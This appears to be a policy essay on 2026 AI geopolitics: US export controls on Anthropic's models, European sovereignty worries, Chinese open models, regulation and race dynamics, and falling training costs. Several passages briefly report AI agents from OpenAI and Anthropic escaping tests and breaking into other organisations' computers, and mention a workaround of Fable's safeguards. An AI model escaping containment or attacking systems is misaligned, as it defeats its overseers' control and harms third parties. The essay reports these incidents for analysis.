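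The White House imposed export controls on Anthropic because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that reportedly gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said people could get similar results from other public models. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that they argued Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and the order took the best tools away from defenders. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

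Washington was worried about misuse by China, Russia and other adversaries, but it wrote the order in terms of nationality. A French hospital engineer therefore lost access on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. (In practice the Russian had less to lose, as Anthropic did not sell to Russia in the first place.)

Allied politicians reacted badly to the cutoff. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a nation relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the most advanced model in the world while British researchers were studying it. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted in Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, agreed that the new models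 raised serious cybersecurity concerns but objected that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners".

These politicians were afraid of losing something useful because of a decision in which they had no say, which is close to what Mearsheimer's reasoning predicts. None of them suggested that the United States would use Mythos against Europe. Walt's and Wendt's accounts explain why the allies did not fear an attack, but they explain less about an ally that withdraws its help.

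European researchers saw the shutdown as a warning but disagreed about how to respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Mythos and would instead secure access through contracts tied to data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks both large data centres and the electricity to run them. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, because losing access to AI in a diplomatic dispute could stop much of a country's economy from working, whereas lacking a bomb has no similar effect.

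The US government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security standards and future releases, and to report malicious use (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

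The allies were still worried after the order ended. In an action plan of July 7, the European Commission conceded that developers outside the EU make most frontier systems and that opaque processes often determine who can use them, according to Sevenard and Cook's *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed it. There was already a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) says neither ENISA nor the British institute received it.

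European businesses seem less troubled than their politicians. Francesca Musiani, a researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, finds that most still put productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty, although the concern is growing. The French defence company Thales signed a cloud partnership with Google the month before the shutdown. Companies can become very dependent on foreign models without planning to if they choose the best available model every year.

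Chinese reactions are harder to compare, since Anthropic did not offer its models in China and the June order took little away from Chinese users. The analysts in Global Times interpret American restrictions as an attempt to protect a technological monopoly, which is also a complaint about exclusion. On October 16, Beijing proposed adding AI technologies to its own list of restricted exports and required exporters to register them immediately, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. If Beijing ever uses such rules to hold back models, countries that chose Chinese AI so that the United States could not cut them off could be cut off by China instead, at least from future versions.

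American systems also alarmed people more directly in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

### Comparing the cases

| Release | Origin and access | Capability against the leaders | Who was alarmed | About what | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Chinese, open | Close to OpenAI's o1 | US officials, investors, several other governments | A shrinking American lead, demand for chips, data sent to China | Banned the app from government devices; Washington delayed blacklisting DeepSeek |
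| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | American, closed, invited users only | Ahead in finding software flaws | European cybersecurity agencies | Misuse by attackers, having no way to test it | Asked for access |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | American, closed | At the frontier | The US government | Misuse by foreign adversaries | Cut off all foreigners for up to 18 days |
| The same models, after the order | American, switched off | At the frontier | French and British politicians, the European Commission | Dependence on the United States | Protested; the Commission called for technological sovereignty |
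| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Chinese, open | Somewhat behind the best | The White House and the Treasury | Copying, use of banned chips, a shrinking lead | Threatened sanctions, considered a ban, later tightened chip rules |

The strongest action in the table is the US government's action against an American company, which conflicts with a simple reading of the fear claim. The severity of a measure is a poor guide to how frightened a government was, because it depends partly on what the government can control. Washington could switch off Fable by sending Anthropic a letter, but it could not have recalled Kimi K3 that way.

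The effect of origin is hard to isolate because the releases differed in several other ways. Both Chinese models were open, so some of the alarm may have been about openness. But officials worried only about openness would have objected to American open-weight models too, and the draft rules of 2025 targeted Chinese models.

Price is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many American companies prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, which threatens the revenue of American developers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when K3 appeared. A government that wants its own companies to lead would be uneasy about any cheap foreign competitor.

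The alleged copying would be a fair reason for anger at a developer from any country, but it is partly tied to Moonshot's origin. American law barred Moonshot from buying GB300 chips because it is Chinese, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer can break rules by doing things that would be routine for a Canadian one. Some of what looks like an explanation other than origin therefore results from earlier American fear of China.

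The comparison's other weakness is that different observers reacted to each model. The reaction to K3 came mainly from Americans, who were always likely to be warier of the Chinese model, while the reaction to Mythos came mainly from Europeans, who had a particular grievance about the American ones. A better test would be how Berlin or Paris would respond to a Chinese model that matched Mythos. The Decoder raised that question in April but could not answer it.

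### Did companies promote the race for their own ends?

Some critics think the alarm over Chinese models has more to do with American business than with China. Transformer makes the fullest case for this. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when it was questioning him about a privacy scandal. Opponents of a California safety bill told voters in 2024 that the bill would let China take the lead. Palantir and Scale AI warned about Chinese military AI while winning large Pentagon contracts.

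Transformer also argues that the story misdescribes China. Beijing's main AI plan is about using the technology across the economy and never mentions AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power to build it.

Sacks's comments fit this account rather well. In January 2025 he said that R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had therefore been right to revoke Biden's AI rules. In July 2026 he said that K3 was no cause for panic because light regulation was working. He concluded both times that the government should regulate less, although he was alarmed about R1 and calm about K3.

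Just Security's article contains a good answer to the critics. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation have documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts and found regular routes from commercial laboratories to the Chinese military. The evidence of distillation is also specific. Anthropic traced more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding, but no such interest explains the procurement contracts. A company can also profit from a true warning, as Transformer accepts when it says that some advocates are sincere.

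Companies' interests also differ. Most of the companies that spoke up about K3 argued against a crackdown, which suggests that the industry as a whole wasn't trying to make Americans fear Chinese AI. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open models, cloud providers earn money by hosting them, and startups want cheap models. Anthropic sells closed models and has long favoured strict chip controls. OpenAI signed the second letter even though it had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy on China.

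Companies did make Americans more afraid of Chinese AI, and they chose when to do it, but they drew on a real rivalry and some real evidence. Their influence matters for the fear claim because it makes the fear less predictable. An important industry that gains more from Chinese models than it loses, as much of Silicon Valley now seems to, will lobby to reduce that fear.

### More fear, or a different fear

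Western governments clearly fear different things depending on where a model comes from. They worried that a Chinese service would pass their data to Beijing, that Chinese companies had copied American work, and that the Chinese military would benefit. They worried that outsiders would misuse the American models and that Washington or Anthropic would take them away. These different fears led several governments to remove DeepSeek from their officials' devices, and led the EU to spend a summer negotiating to put Mythos on its officials' devices.

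The evidence that a model's origin changes how much governments fear it is much weaker. R1 caused alarm in the United States and o1 had not, although the two were about equally capable, but R1 was also open and far cheaper. Senior politicians outside the United States were at least as angry in public about the June order as about any Chinese release. But anger at an ally is different from fear, and a French minister who is furious with Washington may still worry less about Mythos because it is American.

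The claim about fear therefore needs amending for most of the West. Governments without a frontier developer have reason to fear both how China might use advanced AI and that the United States might withhold it. The fear of losing access should grow as American models improve, because a country that runs its hospitals and power grid on a model would lose much more from an order like the one of June 12 than a country that is still testing the model.

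## Would strong states regulate advanced AI heavily?

Predictions that strong states will regulate AI heavily may refer to any of three policies. A government can restrict its own developers, for example by examining their models before release. It can deny the technology to foreigners. It can agree with a rival that both will limit what they build. A government can do a lot of one and little of another. In June 2026 the US government cut off every foreigner from Anthropic's best models, although no federal law required Anthropic to let anyone test them before release.

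### American rules for American developers

The federal government has mostly settled for voluntary promises from AI companies. In the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, leading American AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but a company that ignored the accord would not break any law.

Several states have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois has its own law. The California and New York laws make it easier to find out what developers are doing, but they do not let either state block a release.

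The Trump administration has tried to stop states from legislating even this much, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trump signed an order that December directing government lawyers to contest the states' AI laws and cutting off some federal broadband money to states whose laws were too burdensome.

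The White House also intervened against a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Officials wrote that they were "categorically opposed" to it, in a letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, so Republican voters apparently did not hold the bill against him.

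The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it originally barred states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a version that would preserve stricter state laws and require audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

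Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026), but that could change soon. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Some members of both parties support compulsory safety rules for frontier developers. But Trump can veto a bill, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

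The harshest federal action against an American developer came through export law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required a licence for exports. The order was meant to deny AI to foreigners, but Anthropic responded by switching the models off for Americans too, so it temporarily had the effect of a domestic recall.

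That episode is the best American evidence for heavy regulation of a state's own developers, because the government acted against a leading company and accepted a real loss in doing so. But the government improvised, with no standing procedure for examining the models before release, and it lifted the order within three weeks. Anthropic's rivals could learn from the episode that Washington might act against them, but not how to prevent it.

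### The European Union's new powers

The EU has regulatory powers that the United States lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

So far the Commission has used them to ask questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, the Commission asked both companies on November 6 how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters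 that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that investigations could follow.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

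Any such case would start with a dispute about whether the law applies. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and these agents escaped during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not cover the testing phase, but argued that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. If the companies won this dispute, the Commission would have little power over developers' internal tests, where the worst known incidents of 2026 began.

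The Commission has been firmer about particular uses of AI. Its ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The same day, the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about apps that make these images. Banning a product that almost nobody defends is much easier than deciding whether a generally useful model is too capable to sell.

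The EU is also an awkward example for the claim that strong states will regulate heavily. It has a large market but no leading frontier developer, so its rules fall mainly on American companies. Europe risks losing access to their models, along with American goodwill on trade. Bloomberg notes that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission's willingness to fine OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do if a company in Paris built the world's best model.

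### China's approval rules and its open models

China has come closest to requiring government approval before release. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer public services capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. As part of this process, officials have tested models' answers to politically sensitive questions. The requirement applies to China's own leading companies, so on a simple reading the regulation claim is already true there.

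The rules mostly cover the content that models produce for the Chinese public, though, and a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square may still be very good at hacking into power stations. They also exempt models that the developer does not offer to the public in China. A government could enforce such rules strictly while its companies published model weights that any foreign government could download.

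The spread of AI depends more on whether China will keep allowing those releases. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech warned about the pace of AI. The Wire China (2026) argues that open weights have suited both Beijing and the Chinese industry so far, but limits may now be necessary.

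Releasing open weights helps China win foreign users who might not trust a service run from Beijing, and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. But the risks grow as models improve. Criminals and foreign intelligence services could use a Chinese model against Chinese targets, and the government could not withdraw the copies. A developer that catches up with the Americans also has more reason to sell its best models instead of giving them away.

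Beijing could limit open releases without banning them. It might let companies publish small or older models and keep the strongest ones closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. The export rules that Beijing proposed in October could give officials a way to require this. They have not announced such a policy, and officials could cite Xi's speech for or against one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

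The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

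In a November 10 speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings. Sharing these methods could be useful, since neither country gains if a rival's model escapes its developer's control, but it would not oblige either government to stop a model that failed the tests.

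Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

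The understanding goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, and they have yet to decide what counts as a major military action or as human involvement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Under a loose definition, an officer who approves an AI system's list of targets in two seconds could count as involved.

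The talks did not interrupt the competition either. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen the same week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and left the dispute over chips unresolved. The two governments have so far not agreed to any limit on what either may build.

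### Does a race prevent regulation?

One explanation for the lack of joint limits is that each side fears losing the race if it slows down. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that advanced AI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. If the first country to build AGI wins permanently, each has a reason to release an unfinished system to avoid losing. According to the essay, ignoring the danger is rational because the whole world shares it while the winner keeps the prize.

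The last step does not follow as stated, because a country's danger of being destroyed is no smaller just because everyone else would be destroyed too. Racing could be rational if a government believes its rival will race anyway. It might then think it faces much the same danger whatever it does, and prefer at least a chance of winning.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this distinction central to its case for cooperation. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make a race extremely dangerous. A rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its own country if the developers lost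 control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

The paper concludes that the race is a *trust dilemma* rather than a *prisoner's dilemma*. In both games, each country chooses whether to race or hold back without being sure what the other will do. The numbers below are invented to show the difference. A higher number means a better result for the country making the choice.

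| Outcome for the country choosing | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it prefers to hold back if its rival does too, because even winning the race might lead to war or a loss of control. It races only if it has enough doubt that the rival will hold back.

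How much trust it needs depends on the results. Call them R if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race and S if it holds back alone. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With the numbers in the table, p must be above one half. But a country that believes in a decisive advantage should see holding back alone as a disaster. If S is −8 instead of 1, p must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Such a country has more to gain from cooperation, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it also needs much stronger proof before it cooperates. The Lowy essay could be describing a trust dilemma in which neither side has that proof.

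The disagreement then comes down to verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which inspection has worked before. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue the reverse. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and inspectors would see no difference in anything they could count. They also expect China to cheat, while American courts would hold the United States to its word. (Claude, they disclose, largely wrote the part of their paper about the current state of AI, which includes the passage on inspection.)

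The evidence from 2026 supports Dodge and Hochberg's claim that projects are hard to tell apart. The most capable models are commercial products, and the companies that sell them use the same kinds of chips to train and run them. But their conclusion that verification is impossible is too strong. A training run near the frontier needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. Inspectors could learn roughly how much computing a country was using, even if they might not learn what a model was for. The two governments could base an agreement on that amount, though such an agreement would be cruder than a ban on superintelligence and would need updating as training became more efficient.

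A race also discourages some kinds of domestic regulation much more than others. Rules that delay every release shrink a country's lead, but a government that badly wants to win should favour rules that make laboratories protect their weights from Chinese spies, because those preserve it. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, which fits the racing theory. But the technology industry has also opposed state laws for reasons that have little to do with China. Its trade group CCIA complains about the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules and claims that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, but companies would presumably dislike compliance costs even if China had no AI industry.

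### The tools of denial

A country that leads in a dangerous technology has a reason to keep it scarce, because each new owner reduces the leader's advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union both had this reason to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. With AI, however, the leading country's companies earn money by selling the technology or the machines that run it, so any restriction on foreign access costs some of them revenue.

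Export controls on chips are the most developed tool. The US government requires a licence to export the most advanced chips, and it can often enforce this because chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. The controls affect both training and running AI, since both need hardware. But smugglers can disguise where a server is going. Dodge and Hochberg cite the case of three men charged in Singapore in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling since at least the previous year.

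American chip policy has been less consistent than American rhetoric about China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. Licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues show that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Bessent said in November that the Chinese had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. China's choice to rely on its own industry may have limited these sales as much as American policy did.

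Chip controls would achieve little if a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia, so the government has added rules on cloud access. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule of November 16 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Governments can end a rental far more easily than they can repossess a chip, but only if the cloud company knows who its customer is. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which shows that restricting access to chips can serve an industry.

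*Security of model weights* guards against theft. A laboratory can fix weak points in its computers, restrict which employees can reach the weights, and watch for insiders who might copy them. A single theft can undo years of chip controls for one model, since the thief needs only enough hardware to run it. But security slows researchers down, and a company under pressure to release its next model may spend less on it than would be best for the country. A government that is serious about denying other states advanced AI therefore has to regulate its own developers, at least on security. The EU's AI Act already requires cybersecurity for the riskiest models, but the United States has no general federal standard.

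*Limits on open weights* also restrict a country's own companies, and they work only if they are in place before the weights are published. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, because it thought it would stifle innovation. A US ban on publishing the strongest models would bind American companies but not a developer in Beijing.

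Khawam thinks that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints even after a model is published. The most obvious remaining chokepoint is hardware, since a government can't run a large open-weight model without it, and an unusually large one such as Kimi K3 needs a lot. Chip and cloud controls could limit how many copies a sanctioned state runs at once, or its ability to train the model further. They would do much less against a small model on an ordinary computer, or against a hacking group that needs only a few copies.

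*Action against distillation* is meant to stop foreigners from learning too much from a closed model's answers. Developers can verify customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns of questions and close accounts. Governments can blacklist companies that get around these measures, as American officials threatened to do to Moonshot. But a developer cannot hide the answers from distillers without also hiding them from paying customers, and a distiller can pose as an ordinary customer or buy access through one. Dodge and Hochberg cite reports that customers in China used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud to train their own models, even after OpenAI had stopped serving China directly.

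### A shared interest against rogue actors?

The best-known attempt to make denial serve both superpowers is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They propose that the great powers deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that looks likely to succeed. They also want all states to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

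They describe three parts of this nonproliferation policy and compare each to controls on other weapons. *Compute security* means tracking advanced chips, as governments try to track enriched uranium. States would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. *Information security* means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. *AI security* means technical safeguards that stop people from using a model to cause harm, much as companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens.

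The proposal does not require the superpowers to trust each other. An engineered virus released by a terrorist group could kill people in China as easily as in the United States, so each country would benefit from the other's precautions. Each could protect its own laboratories without waiting for a treaty. The incident channel agreed in September is a small sign that both governments see some of the same dangers.

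A serious objection is that the United States and China do not agree on who the rogue actors are. China may share the American view of a terrorist group, but North Korea is its treaty ally, and Iran sells it oil. Beijing might prefer a North Korea with good cyber weapons to one that collapsed. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny AI technology to "China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea." If Washington took that advice, it would be asking China to help enforce a policy aimed partly at China.

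A chip that reports its location could reveal a smuggler, but it could also help the United States track Chinese data centres. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking functions. China is unlikely to see a tracking system as a shared defence against terrorists while the United States is using similar tools to hold back Chinese companies.

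The superpowers have sometimes cooperated against states that one of them was protecting, so the objection is not decisive. China voted repeatedly for UN sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme, though it vetoed new ones in 2022. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump spoke there of a mutual interest in Iran not having a nuclear weapon. But China can oppose a nuclear weapon without giving up a business, whereas to keep capable AI from Iran it would have to stop its developers from publishing the model weights that bring them customers everywhere. The shared interest is therefore strongest in safeguards against terrorists and weakest in keeping AI from pariah states, which are the states that the claim about AI's spread mostly concerns.

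### What strong states are willing to restrict

Of the three kinds of regulation, the evidence best supports denial. American restrictions on chips and cloud services are binding, and Congress may soon strengthen them. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both want chip restrictions in the year-end defence bill. The two parties are much further from agreeing on rules for American laboratories. Fear of a Chinese lead would explain this difference, but so would a preference for rules that mostly burden foreigners.

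Countries increasingly regulate their own developers, but no major power has yet both set binding rules on dangerous capabilities for its own frontier developers and shown that it will enforce them over time. China enforces rules about content, the EU's powers apply mostly to foreign companies, and the American government once stopped a leading model without a settled procedure. This could change quickly. The June order took effect within hours, and an accident much worse than the break-ins of 2026 might persuade a government to accept drawbacks that it now refuses.

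The regulations that strong states currently favour would also do less to separate them from weaker states than the argument implies. A state that can buy few advanced chips can still download a Chinese model for free. Unless Beijing stops its companies from releasing their best model weights abroad, the spread of AI will depend more on how quickly good models become cheap to run than on what Washington forbids.

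## How quickly does a frontier capability become cheap?

The best AI models keep getting more expensive to make, even though the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. OpenAI paid at least $4.6 million for the computing that trained GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. But two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that when computing becomes more productive, a developer can make the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. The leading developers compete to have the best model, so they build the better one, and they have also raised their budgets.

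A weaker state doesn't have to match those budgets to get the capabilities a frontier model had a few years ago. How long it has to wait depends on how fast the cost falls and whether it has to train the model itself.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

Better hardware is the steadiest cause of falling costs. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Algorithms improved faster. Every nine months from 2012 to 2022, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed accuracy in recognising images, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these gains would cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

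Language models show the same trend, though less neatly. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and scored 126 on the organisation's index of general capability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took less than a quarter as many calculations and scored 141.

The spread of knowledge is another reason a capability gets cheaper to reproduce after someone has demonstrated it at the frontier, according to *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026). Engineers change jobs, and developers publish some of their methods. Even a secretive developer reveals that the capability is possible, so imitators don't have to spend money finding out.

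Distillation also lowers the cost, because the imitator uses a model that somebody else paid to train. Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens (both figures are illustrative), the answers would have cost about $800,000 in total, less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. According to Just Security, MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade its own model's answers, so that the model could learn from the grades.

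Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions against the laboratories, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much ability a developer gains through distillation, and that the gain probably varies with the skill being copied and how well the laboratory uses the data. Distillation makes training cheaper, but the state or company using it still needs engineers, chips and a capable model to start from.

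When a developer publishes a model's weights, users don't have to pay to train the model. This makes a larger difference to weaker states than any other cause of falling costs, but unlike cheaper chips, it depends on the developer's choice.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the link between money and performance with two functions. A developer that invests *i* dollars in training gets *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) calculations, where *f*ₕ depends on the price of hardware. Those calculations produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on the quality of the algorithms. Putting the two together gives

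p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

If chips get cheaper or algorithms get better, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can afford it (the *access effect*). An actor with a fixed budget also reaches a higher level of performance than before (the *performance effect*).

They illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gains X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor has something more advanced. The large investor encounters new capabilities first because more money buys more performance at any given date. These include dangerous capabilities, even ones the developer was not looking for.

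A small calculation shows why the leader's advantage can survive even as everyone's costs fall. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of effective computing, which is investment multiplied by an efficiency factor *E*. (This is a simplification; Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the exact shape of the curve.) Then the leader's performance is *k* ln(*E* × *i*₁), the follower's is *k* ln(*E* × *i*₂), and the gap between them is

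k ln(i₁ / i₂).

If the leader and the follower benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, the gap between them depends only on how much more the leader spends.

The model rests on three assumptions, and Pilz and colleagues accept that all three are false in practice. One is that everyone's investment stays constant. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones, which widened their lead. Another is that everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency. But leading developers now keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI described in detail how it made GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no such detail about GPT-4. Google, Amazon and Meta also design some of their own chips and can probably use them more cheaply than outsiders can.

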